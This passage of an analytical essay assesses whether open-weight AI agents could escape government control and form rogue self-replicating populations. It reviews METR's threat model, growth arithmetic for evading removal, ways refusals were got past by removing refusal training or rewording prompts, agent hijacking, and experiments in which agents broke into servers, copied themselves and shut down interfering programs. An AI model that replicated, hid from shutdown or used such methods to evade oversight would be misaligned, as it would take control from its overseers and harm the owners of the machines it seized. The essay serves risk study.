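The last row has open cells because Kimi K3 failed on all 41 flaws. The three-month gap above it understates how far Kimi K3 was behind the frontier. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models finished it six or seven times. That difference may not matter much to an attacker who can keep trying, but it matters a great deal to an agent that would be caught after its first failure.

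Defenders can use the lag to repair the flaws that a rogue system would need, but a repair can also show a weaker model where the flaw is. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So better defensive AI helps only if people install its repairs quickly.

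A besieged government might lack the computers for the largest models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on advanced data-centre chips, which sanctions or bombing could put out of reach. Losing access to such chips would lengthen the lag, though perhaps not by much. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Running costs are low. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

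### Whether benchmarks flatter open-weight models

A defender of premise 2 can reply that all these figures overstate how capable open-weight models are. Developers know the public benchmarks and can train for them, while a war produces long, unfamiliar tasks that nobody has trained a model for. The lag on such tasks could be much longer than the figures suggest.

Good evidence supports part of this. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) tested the model on benchmarks it had chosen in advance, some of them not public, and found a lag of about eight months.

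CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows a similar pattern. On a public benchmark of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6.

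For long and unfamiliar work, then, eight months is probably a better estimate of the lag than three or four, but it is still a short time. A model eight months behind in May 2026 was about as capable as GPT-5, one of the best models in the world the previous August. The reply would work as a defense of premise 3 only if open-weight models were not improving on unfamiliar tasks, but a month after GLM-5.2 came out, Kimi K3 got six steps further through The Last Ones than GLM-5.2 had.

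### Removing the training to refuse

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. UK AISI says people who have a model's parameters can often reverse this training easily. CAISI agrees that open-weight models are vulnerable and names one method, abliteration, which finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and suppresses it. Neither institute measured how much work it takes to reverse the training or whether doing so makes the model less capable, and CAISI tested every model with its refusal training intact.

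Their tests suggest that an army might not need to remove any safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and UK AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building attacks on real software without saying that the purpose was malicious. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

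A model that never refuses is mainly a misuse problem, but the danger of misalignment also grows because the developer can no longer intervene. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for dangerous behaviour, ban a customer or withdraw the model, even if the customer has taken no precautions. Once a government has downloaded a model's parameters, the developer can do none of this. In the invented model of incidents, the chance that safeguards stop a departure, *d*, then depends entirely on a government that has decided not to use them.

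### Hijacking by an enemy

An enemy can also turn an agent against its operator by hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a captured document. Security researchers call this agent hijacking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and handed over users' passwords.

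GLM-5.2 was much harder to hijack. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks against it in July 2026, and none worked. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. Open-weight models can therefore resist hijacking fairly well, and a government that chose carefully could avoid the most vulnerable ones.

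CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once. More capable models were not consistently harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true.

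A wartime enemy that learns which open-weight model the other side uses can also download a copy and practise in private until an attack works. A careless government is unlikely to check what its AI agents read.

A hijacked agent does things its operator would reject, but it is carrying out the enemy's wishes, so hijacking is closer to sabotage than to the misalignment in premise 3. Hijacking also may not lead to a catastrophe. An enemy that hijacks an agent in charge of missiles would probably want to prevent a launch, though an armed group that wants to draw a third country into the war might want the agent to fire them.

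## Whether modest agents could form a population nobody can shut down

An agent that runs on an open-weight model and escapes a government's control can download a new copy of the model's weights onto any machine able to run it, so it does not need to smuggle the weights out. This might lead to what researchers call rogue replication, in which agents that no human controls set up new copies of themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown.

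Forming a population nobody can shut down would take much less ability than a takeover, because the agents would only have to keep appearing a little faster than people remove them.

### METR's threat model

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, describes how one uncontrolled agent could grow into a population large enough to do serious harm.

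The path to a population of agents that nobody can shut down begins when a model gets beyond its developer's control. The developer may publish the parameters, thieves may steal them, or the model may copy them out itself. Open-weight models are already beyond their developers' control. The missing element is an agent that runs with nobody in charge, and a reckless government could create one by accident. For example, it might give an agent an open-ended task and a budget, then lose a war and leave the agent working on servers that no official remembers.

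The agents next need an income. METR's main example is business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to persuade staff to send them money. METR estimated that rogue agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Such fraud suits modest models fairly well, since much of the work is emailing many people plausibly and following up with the few who answer. Collecting the money is harder because banks check identities and block suspicious transfers, so the agents would need stolen accounts, cryptocurrency or human accomplices. The 5% share is also an assumption about how well the agents would do against human fraudsters, who have years of practice.

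Once the agents have money, they can look for computing power. Having no legal identity makes it harder for them to rent servers, but METR thought shell companies would probably get them past basic customer checks. They could also buy gaming graphics cards from shops. METR estimated such cards made up about 10% of the computing power then available for running AI models.

Each agent could then pay for more agents. METR put the dangerous scale at the computing power of more than 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. If an H100 cost $1 an hour to rent, 10,000 would cost about $88 million a year, which hundreds of millions of dollars from fraud would easily cover. A model as small as Qwen3.5-27B, which Huang and colleagues tested, would probably fit on one H100, so a population on this scale could have at least 10,000 such agents working at once.

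By then, people would presumably be trying to shut the agents down. METR says the agents could respond by spreading themselves over many small, hidden groups of computers. After speaking to experts, it concluded that agents could probably hide most of these groups if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous. A weak agent may not manage that, since it might make mistakes such as paying for two hidden sites from the same account, which would lead the police from one to the other.

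METR saw no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents forming a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. It was less sure that the threat was important. Its authors disagreed about this, and METR gave rogue replication a lower priority than other dangers. There is a good case for that ranking, because a large population does not automatically cause a catastrophe. If a model cannot design a biological weapon, ten thousand copies of it still cannot. A model that could do catastrophic harm from hiding could probably do it sooner from inside the company that built it, where it would already have chips and access.

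### When the population grows

Replication tolerates failure better than a takeover plan does. A plan with ten necessary steps fails if any one of them fails, but an agent that fails in most of its attempts to copy itself can try again elsewhere, and if someone catches it, the other agents carry on.

Suppose each agent finds *f* usable targets a day, meaning machines that it could rent or break into and that could run a copy of it. It manages to set up a working copy on a fraction *p* of those targets. People remove a fraction *r* of all the agents each day. The number of agents then changes each day by

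(*f* × *p* − *r*) × the current number of agents.

The population grows if *f* × *p*, the number of new copies per agent per day, is greater than *r*. It stays the same size if the two are equal and shrinks if *f* × *p* is smaller.

For example, suppose an agent finds one usable target every two days, copies itself successfully a third of the time, and runs for ten days on average before people remove it. Each agent makes 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.165 copies a day, and people remove 10% of the agents a day, so the population grows by 6.5% a day and doubles in about 11 days. If the same agent finds a target only every ten days, it makes 0.033 copies a day, which is below the removal rate, and the population dies out.

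The table varies these assumptions. All the numbers are invented.

| Usable targets per agent | Success rate | Average time before removal | Net change a day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 2 days | 0.33 | 10 days | +6.5% | Doubles in 11 days |
| One every 2 days | 0.33 | 5 days | −3.5% | Halves in 20 days |
| One every 10 days | 0.33 | 10 days | −6.7% | Halves in 10 days |
| One every 10 days | 0.33 | 60 days | +1.6% | Doubles in 42 days |
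| One every 2 days | 0.05 | 60 days | +0.8% | Doubles in 83 days |

The last row poses a problem for premise 3. The agent in that row is weak, failing 19 times out of 20, yet its population doubles in less than three months because people take two months to remove each copy. Ability matters in this model, since a better agent finds more targets and succeeds more often, but slow removal can make up for very low ability.

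Removing the agents could be slow during and after a war. The people who would normally notice a strange program on a server may have fled or joined the army. Police forces on opposite sides will not share evidence. If the government that launched the agents has fallen, its successor may not know that they exist. Bombing and power cuts would stop some agents by disabling the machines they run on, but only where the war is being fought.

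Chance matters a lot at the start. With the numbers in the first row, a population that begins with one agent still has about a 61% chance of dying out, because people may happen to remove the first few copies before they spread. If it begins with ten, the chance falls below 1%. A government that runs thousands of agents and loses track of a few dozen can't rely on those agents dying out by luck.

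Growth would also slow as the agents ran out of machines. Suppose there are 50,000 suitable machines, and the rate at which each agent finds new ones falls in proportion to the share already occupied. With the first row's figures, the population levels off at about 39% of the machines, or nearly 20,000 agents. Defenders would then remove about 2,000 agents a day, and as many new ones would replace them. To eliminate the population, defenders would have to cut the average time before removal from ten days to less than about six, or protect enough machines that the agents find targets too rarely to replace those removed.

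Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that traditional worms such as WannaCry relied on flaws chosen in advance, so people could stop them by repairing those flaws. The worm they describe runs open-weight models on the machines it breaks into. If such a worm can look for a different flaw when the first no longer works, a single repair will lower *f*, but not to zero. The worm also doesn't need the fraud income that METR discusses, because the owners of the machines pay for the electricity.

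For a population of agents that rent their machines to grow, each agent must earn enough to cover its running costs and to replace agents that are removed. Suppose an agent spends $24 a day on its server, and setting up another copy with a new account and a false identity costs $240. An agent that earns $30 a day has $6 left over, so it can afford a new copy every 40 days, or 0.025 copies a day. If 10% of agents are removed each day, the population would die out even though every agent is profitable. Each agent would have to earn more than $48 a day, twice its running costs, for the population to grow.

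The calculation treats each removal as a separate event, but identical copies leave similar traces. Once investigators can recognise one agent, they may be able to find hundreds of others in the same week. A population of weak agents that never change their methods could therefore collapse suddenly after months of growth.

### The 2024 debate over how much it matters

A few months before METR published its threat model, several researchers debated whether such a population would be a catastrophe or a nuisance. Segerie said in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024) that AI safety researchers were neglecting the threat and should make a non-proliferation treaty their first proposal. He used "adaptation" to mean that the agents could also change their behaviour to overcome new obstacles.

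Segerie worried most about persistence. People could share the original model over file-sharing networks, and agents could lie dormant on ordinary computers. Even shutting down the internet, which would gradually leave cities without food, might not remove every copy, and one remaining copy could start the spread again. He expected the first replicating agents to be crude, and thought people could probably stop them if the agents caused enough disruption. But he gave a 60% chance that agents able to adapt fully, including by hiding and resisting shutdown, would set off a gradual, irreversible loss of control.

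The AI researcher Richard Ngo took the opposite view. He argued that rogue agents would live on the fringes of society and constantly have to fight off attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If they grew rich enough to spend large sums, they would attract the police. Ngo accepted that replication by systems far more intelligent than people would be terrible. For systems of roughly human ability, he was more worried about the millions of other AI models that people would deploy on purpose, some in very sensitive jobs. He compared rogue replicators to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China were racing to build something worse than nuclear weapons.

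Ngo also said that researchers had first used autonomous replication mainly as a benchmark, because it was easier to measure than the dangers they really cared about, and a model that could not replicate probably could not do anything worse. This fits the inability arguments in safety cases, where failing at a fairly easy task is reassuring, but it doesn't follow that success is a disaster.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with much of this but thought the harm would be greater. Governments might one day want to slow AI development, and rogue agents that kept improving themselves would make that harder. He guessed that powerful rogue systems might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could easily restrain rogue agents too. Greenblatt thought that was likely, perhaps 60%, but not likely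 enough to reassure him.

They also disagreed about how easily governments could cut off the agents' computing power. Ngo thought it would be hard to stop the agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for chips. Greenblatt doubted that, because it would mean controlling everyone who buys or rents a powerful server. He also guessed that an agent would need to be a decent software engineer, though not an outstanding one, to replicate on its own. Ngo conceded that this was probably right.

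Wijk made the most detailed case that such agents could persist. Many graphics cards were in private hands, untracked, and sellers asked few questions. Agents could pay people to buy cards in shops or to set up fake AI start-ups. If the United States and its allies began confiscating or buying up the cards, other countries might adopt looser rules, perhaps to attract AI specialists frustrated by the controls. The agents could operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so that finding one would not expose the rest. Wijk pointed out that governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks despite spending heavily.

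But he concluded only that rogue agents of about human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the world tried hard. He expected them to be cut off from most of the chip supply, and he did not claim that replication alone would let them take over or do significant damage. To do that, they would probably need to be much more capable, to have many more resources, or to be already "deployed aggressively in key areas of the military".

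Wijk's last condition describes what a desperate government might do. Greenblatt raised a similar point about AI companies, whose agents might do serious harm with the access the company gave them even if they were too weak to survive outside it. Wijk agreed that his argument covered only agents operating independently. An army's agents could therefore be dangerous because of the weapons they control, or hard to remove because they have spread, but copies that spread would not necessarily control the weapons. A copy on a stolen laptop abroad, for example, would need to have kept the passwords and a connection to control the missile battery.

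The debate therefore supports premise 3 when the danger is takeover, but weakens it when the danger is a lasting population. Neither Ngo nor Wijk thought modest agents would conquer the world by multiplying. Ngo's best arguments are about whether the agents could compete with the leading companies, but agents do not have to compete with anyone to survive on neglected computers.

By 2026 the debate over whether modest agents could form a population nobody can shut down had turned to neglected computers. Owners of the most advanced chips watch them closely, because every idle or stolen hour costs money. Frontier models can also help defenders find flaws before weaker agents do. Old office computers get much less attention. Many organisations still leave known flaws unrepaired for months, and they have to pay for their defences while rogue agents steal what they need. Frontier models could protect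 most of the valuable machines and still leave enough low-value ones for a population of weak agents to run on.

### Agents that call someone else's model

METR's threat model assumes that a replicating agent takes a complete AI model with it. A newer version of the threat, from early 2026, involves "personality self-replicators", agents that copy only the short files that define them and get their intelligence from a model running elsewhere.

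The idea followed the sudden popularity of OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into an agent. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, hold an OpenClaw agent's character and instructions. The agent reasons by sending requests over the internet to a model, often a commercial one. To replicate, it would copy its files to another server, install OpenClaw there and connect the new copy to a model. The files are less than a millionth the size of a large model's parameters and would take about a second to upload. Several hosting companies offer small servers free, so the agent might not need money to start.

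This weakens premise 2. Suppose a besieged government runs its agents on an old open-weight model, and one of them escapes. If the agent finds or steals a password for a commercial service, it can connect itself to a frontier model that its government could never have given it, and quickly become much more capable.

However, the company that runs a borrowed model can cut the agent off, which nobody can do to an agent with its own copy. In early 2026 only a few companies had models good enough for long independent tasks, so those companies could have stopped most replicators. They would first have had to find them among customers who together send and receive tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of text) a day. An agent that calls a model every few minutes looks much like any other automated customer.

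Early replicators would also have had trouble opening accounts, because websites try to block automated visitors. Agents built on commercial models also tended to stop and ask a person for permission. Removing the model's safety training would help with this, and anyone can do that to an open-weight model. As open-weight models improve, an agent could also switch to one whenever a company cut it off. Personality self-replicators would then be much like the agents in METR's threat model.

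These agents may also evolve more easily. Natural selection requires copies that differ and pass on their differences. Copies of one model's parameters are identical, and a weak agent on a poor machine will struggle to retrain them. But any agent can edit a text file. It might add a note to use a different hosting company or to stay quiet at night, and its later copies would inherit that note.

In the first row of the table above, people remove 10% of the agents each day. Suppose that a variant making up 1% of the population hides slightly better, so that people remove only 8% of those agents each day. If nothing else changes, the variant will make up half of the population after about 230 days, even if no agent wants this. A population could therefore begin with a few agents that copied themselves by accident, because of a badly worded instruction, and later consist mostly of agents that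 are good at surviving.

Segerie thought such pressure would eventually push surviving agents towards a full takeover. Ngo considered the general argument from natural selection fairly weak, since evolution is slow compared with deliberate design by well-funded companies. Ngo seems right about takeover, because edits to a text file cannot give an agent abilities its model lacks, though they could make the agent harder to find.

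### How developers rank the threat

Leading AI companies now give autonomous replication lower priority. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will strengthen its safeguards, originally included a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced it with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities in general. A model that reaches the checkpoint must undergo more tests but does not automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

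OpenAI made a similar change to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It placed autonomous replication and adaptation among its research categories, which are for dangers it studies but that do not yet meet the criteria for its main list. The main list includes biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI systems that improve themselves.

The companies' ranking makes sense for deciding which abilities of their own next model deserve the most attention. A model that could speed up AI research or help make a biological weapon is probably more dangerous than one that can rent a server. But the ranking is little help in assessing an open-weight model that a government runs and has stopped supervising, and neither company could strengthen the safeguards on that model.

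The concern remains. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers that work together without their owners' knowledge). A few thousand weak agents on old machines would be far below the scale that METR considered dangerous, but they could still form such a botnet.

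## Experiments on weaker models copying themselves to other machines

Several research groups have measured how often an AI agent can set up a working copy of itself on another machine. They have mostly used open-weight models, because a copied agent that runs on a closed model would still depend on the developer's servers. In the earliest experiments the agent already had access to a second machine, while in later ones it had to break into one first or work with only cheap household hardware.

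### When the agent already has a second machine

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 32 AI systems at Fudan University in Shanghai, each a different model in the same general-purpose harness. The researchers told each system to replicate itself but not how. The system had to log in to a second machine, move its parameters and harness there, install any missing software and start the copy. An attempt succeeded only if the copy answered requests and could keep running without the original.

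Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves in at least one of ten attempts. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. Some agents also shut down other programs that interfered with them, which the researchers had not expected.

These models were weak even in early 2025, when the best of them ranked well below OpenAI's o1 on public leaderboards. Ten attempts is a small sample, and one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The same group had earlier reported success rates of 50% and 90% for two models with about 70 billion parameters, and a commentary, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, pointed out gaps in that study's statistics. The exact percentages matter less than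 the fact that a model with 14 billion parameters could do the task at all.

But having a second machine ready removes most of the obstacles in METR's threat model, such as earning money and renting a server under a false identity. AISI designed RepliBench, a set of tests that covers more of them. Its 86 tasks fall into four groups: obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters out of a developer's systems, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there for a long time. AISI found that the first five frontier models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but could complete many of the steps involved. They were good at obtaining computing power but much worse at replicating onto it and keeping their access.

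*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on AISI's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Because the measure tests tasks separately, a 60% score does not mean that a model could replicate from start to finish 60% of the time. If replication took four independent stages and a model passed each one 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI does not claim that a model that passes every task could complete the whole process.

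### When the agent has to break in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research tested the whole process. They told each agent to break into a named server and put a full copy of a model and its harness there. The server ran a website with one planted flaw of a common type. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get an administrator's login details, take control of the server and start the copy, all without human help.

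The open-weight agents, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, copied themselves. One agent broke in and then started a second to do the copying, so that neither would run out of room in its context window (the limited amount of text a model can work with at once). The closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI had no access to their own parameters and could not copy themselves, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. In those runs, a single agent did both the break-in and the installation.

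| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
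| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Qwen3.6-27B beat an open-weight model more than four times its size. It also did better than the best closed models of the previous summer, which supports the earlier point that a model ranked as weak this year can be stronger than last year's best.

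Air and colleagues go further and say that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4, since both succeeded in 33% of the runs they did not refuse. That comparison is less reliable because the two models did different tasks. GPT-5.4 had to install a model whose files take up about 119 gigabytes, while Qwen3.6-27B copied its own much smaller files with help from a second agent.

### Where the attempts failed

For most of these models, breaking in was easier than the other stages. The next table leaves out refusals and counts how many runs reached each stage.

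| Model | Runs | Took control of the server | Copied the parameters | Started the model | Copy answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

Claude Opus 4 took control of the server in every run but produced a working copy in only two of 36 tries. Opus 4.6, nine months later, was no better at breaking in. It improved only at moving the model and getting it to run, which is ordinary system administration that customers want from an AI agent. A developer probably couldn't hold this ability back without making its model worse at useful work, so the ability will presumably keep spreading to smaller models.

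The Qwen models failed at different stages. Qwen3.6-27B didn't find login details in 20 of its 48 runs, and in another 11 it copied its parameters but couldn't start the copy. Qwen3.5-122B took control 30 times, but in half of those runs the second agent never started.

Air and colleagues blame most of the late failures on full context windows and file transfers that took too long, rather than on limits of ability. That seems a little generous, since keeping track of a long task is an ability too. But a better harness could prevent many of these failures. The tests used general-purpose harnesses that nobody had adapted to the task, and Air and colleagues did not train any model for replication.

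### What the refusals do to the scores

Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of its 124 runs on the first server, usually because it considered the task unauthorised access. Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their success rates. This is reasonable for estimating what a model could do for an operator who has removed its training to refuse, but it makes the models look more dangerous than they are as released. With refusals included, GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33% to 15%.

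Air and colleagues also used 22 versions of the prompt and found that describing the task differently could often get past a refusal. The remaining runs therefore overrepresent the prompts that the model was less likely to refuse. Nobody knows whether it would have done as well in the runs it refused.

The refusals offer little reassurance about a desperate government's agents. They show that a model recognised a request to break into a server, and a government that wants hacking agents will have stopped such refusals before deployment.

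### Copies that make copies

An agent that copies itself is a much bigger problem if its copies can also copy themselves. Air and colleagues tested whether they could by having copies on servers that Qwen3.5-122B had set up attack further servers, each with a different flaw. The copies succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%) against the second server. Against the third, they refused in 327 of 421 runs and succeeded in 6 of the other 94 (6%).

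Multiplying the three success rates implies that an unbroken chain of three copies would happen about once in a thousand tries, but a population can grow without unbroken chains.

In another experiment, Air and colleagues gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. The researchers stopped it there, although the last copy was working and could have attacked another target. The chain succeeded once, which is not enough to estimate a success rate. If each attempt had the 33% chance of success found in the main experiment, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries.

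In some runs the agent realised that the parameters were available on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and downloaded them from there without anyone suggesting it. Opus 4.6 did this most often. Defenders who watch for large transfers from an infected machine would miss copies made this way, although they could still notice the download.

### How real servers differ from the test servers

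The servers in Palisade's experiments were much easier to break into than well-run company servers. Each had a single flaw that was simple to exploit, and the login details were stored where the website could reach them, which is rare in practice. The servers had no firewall, no limit on repeated requests and nothing to detect an intruder. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* repeats what Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told the Guardian, that such test environments are "like soft jelly in many cases". He thought the research had value but expected a much less frightening result in a company with even moderate monitoring.

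The prompt also gave the agents the server's address. A rogue agent would have to search the internet for a server that it could break into and that had a graphics processor with enough memory to run the model. Few servers on the public internet have one. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test it. In terms of the growth model in the previous section, they measured the success rate *p* on easy targets, but nobody knows how many usable targets *f* a real agent would find.

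Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour, and it is small enough for the best gaming cards. This is partly why people worry more about the trend in the results than their present level. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside commentator Casanova-Mazet said, "What is genuinely new is the trajectory," and pointed to the rise from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models within 12 months.

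O'Reilly's objection is strongest for companies that monitor their networks and weaker for the neglected computers that a population of weak agents would be most likely to use, provided those computers can run a model.

### A worm that spreads through a mixed network

The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues described in June 2026 partly avoids the shortage of graphics processors. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help. This one runs its model on only some of the machines it infects and uses others to extend its reach, so not every infected machine needs powerful hardware. The University of Toronto-led team released it on a closed network of Linux and Windows computers and smaller internet-connected devices, which had flaws common on real company networks.

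Forrester, a consultancy, reports in *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* that the researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each time. It gives an overall success rate of 73.8%, but only 52% for exploiting specific published flaws and 55% for exploiting general types of weakness. The overall figure is higher than both, so it must include something easier or measure something else.

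By Forrester's figures, the worm failed in almost half of its attempts to exploit a flaw, and Forrester notes that modern security software could have detected those failures. Failed attempts matter less on unmonitored machines, but on a monitored network each one gives defenders another chance to notice the worm. In August, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, discussed research on self-sustaining AI worms that found an overall success rate of roughly 37% for a full attack. Clark considered that rate high enough to be concerning, but low enough for the experiment to be a useful test of future open-weight models.

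GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed a small group of experts about the damage such worms could cause. When the experts assumed this ability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. GovAI warns that these estimates are highly uncertain. Damage on that scale would be a large disaster by most standards, even if the worm did not take over anything.

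### A language model on fifteen television boxes

The experiments closest to the idea of agents running on neglected computers come from Anthropic. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at cheap internet-connected devices such as off-brand television boxes and smart ovens. Their report of 12 October 2026 combines three experiments, which the news coverage sometimes conflated.

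Zhou and Freeman first tested whether such hardware could run a useful model. They bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each, connected them and divided a Google model with 26 billion parameters among them. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory and held two layers of the model, according to Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026). Every token had to pass through all the boxes in turn. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly one word every three seconds.

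In the second experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to get a model running on unfamiliar machines. It succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, including small hobbyist boards, Apple computers and data-centre chips. When each agent left notes for the next, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation of agents to between 61% and 84% in later ones. The gain came from the notes, because the model stayed the same throughout.

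An agent spread from machine to machine only in the third experiment. Zhou and Freeman set up eight simulated Android devices, each with an administration port that had no password. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

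GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, however. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so even 250 of the television boxes combined could not hold it in memory. It ran on a separate server throughout the test and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, on each device. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

The only model that could manage the whole sequence was too large to fit on the devices. Zhou and Freeman say that models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. They acknowledge, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). Saxton tried a still smaller model at home, with 1 billion parameters, and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It tried to switch on a garage light that was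 not on the list and did not exist.

Zhou and Freeman let a small model ask Claude Opus 4.8 for advice, but the small model did no better because it did not know what to ask. This is some evidence against the worry that an escaped weak agent could become dangerous just by getting an account with a frontier model. The agent would probably have to let the stronger model make the decisions, as in the trials that GLM-5.2 directed.

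Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, thinks that even "self-replicating" is the wrong word. He told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that a real AI botnet would probably put a small coordination program on most devices, which would take instructions from elsewhere in the network. He expects AI to take over the work of adapting botnet software to each new type of device, which people have had to do until now. This matters for the argument about weak systems because such a botnet would need only a few machines that can run a capable model. It would also be easier to stop if defenders found those machines.

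### Whether two million boxes would equal 40 H100s

Zhou and Freeman estimated how much AI work a very large botnet of such boxes could do. They used Kimwolf, a real botnet that had infected more than two million devices at its peak, and concluded that a fleet of that size would have about the same capacity as 40 H100 chips. The steps are easy to check. If 15 boxes run one copy of the 26-billion-parameter model, two million boxes run

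2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000 copies.

At 0.39 tokens a second each, they produce

133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second.

The botnet equals 40 H100s only if one H100 produces about 1,300 tokens a second with the same model. The arithmetic is consistent, but the estimate depends mostly on the H100's speed. If an H100 handling many requests at once produced 5,200 tokens a second, the botnet would equal only ten H100s.

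The figure of 0.39 tokens a second is also probably too high for a real botnet. Zhou and Freeman's boxes were on one local network, where messages travel quickly, and Tom's Hardware points out that 4 gigabytes is a lot of memory for such cheap devices. But a real botnet might include gaming computers and other machines much faster than a television box.

In METR's threat model, a rogue population becomes dangerous at more than 10,000 H100s, 250 times the capacity of this botnet. It would need about 500 million boxes of the same speed to reach that threshold. At the earlier assumption of $1 an hour per H100, renting the equivalent of the entire two-million-box botnet would cost about $350,000 a year. Agents that could earn money from fraud would do much better to rent chips than to build a botnet.

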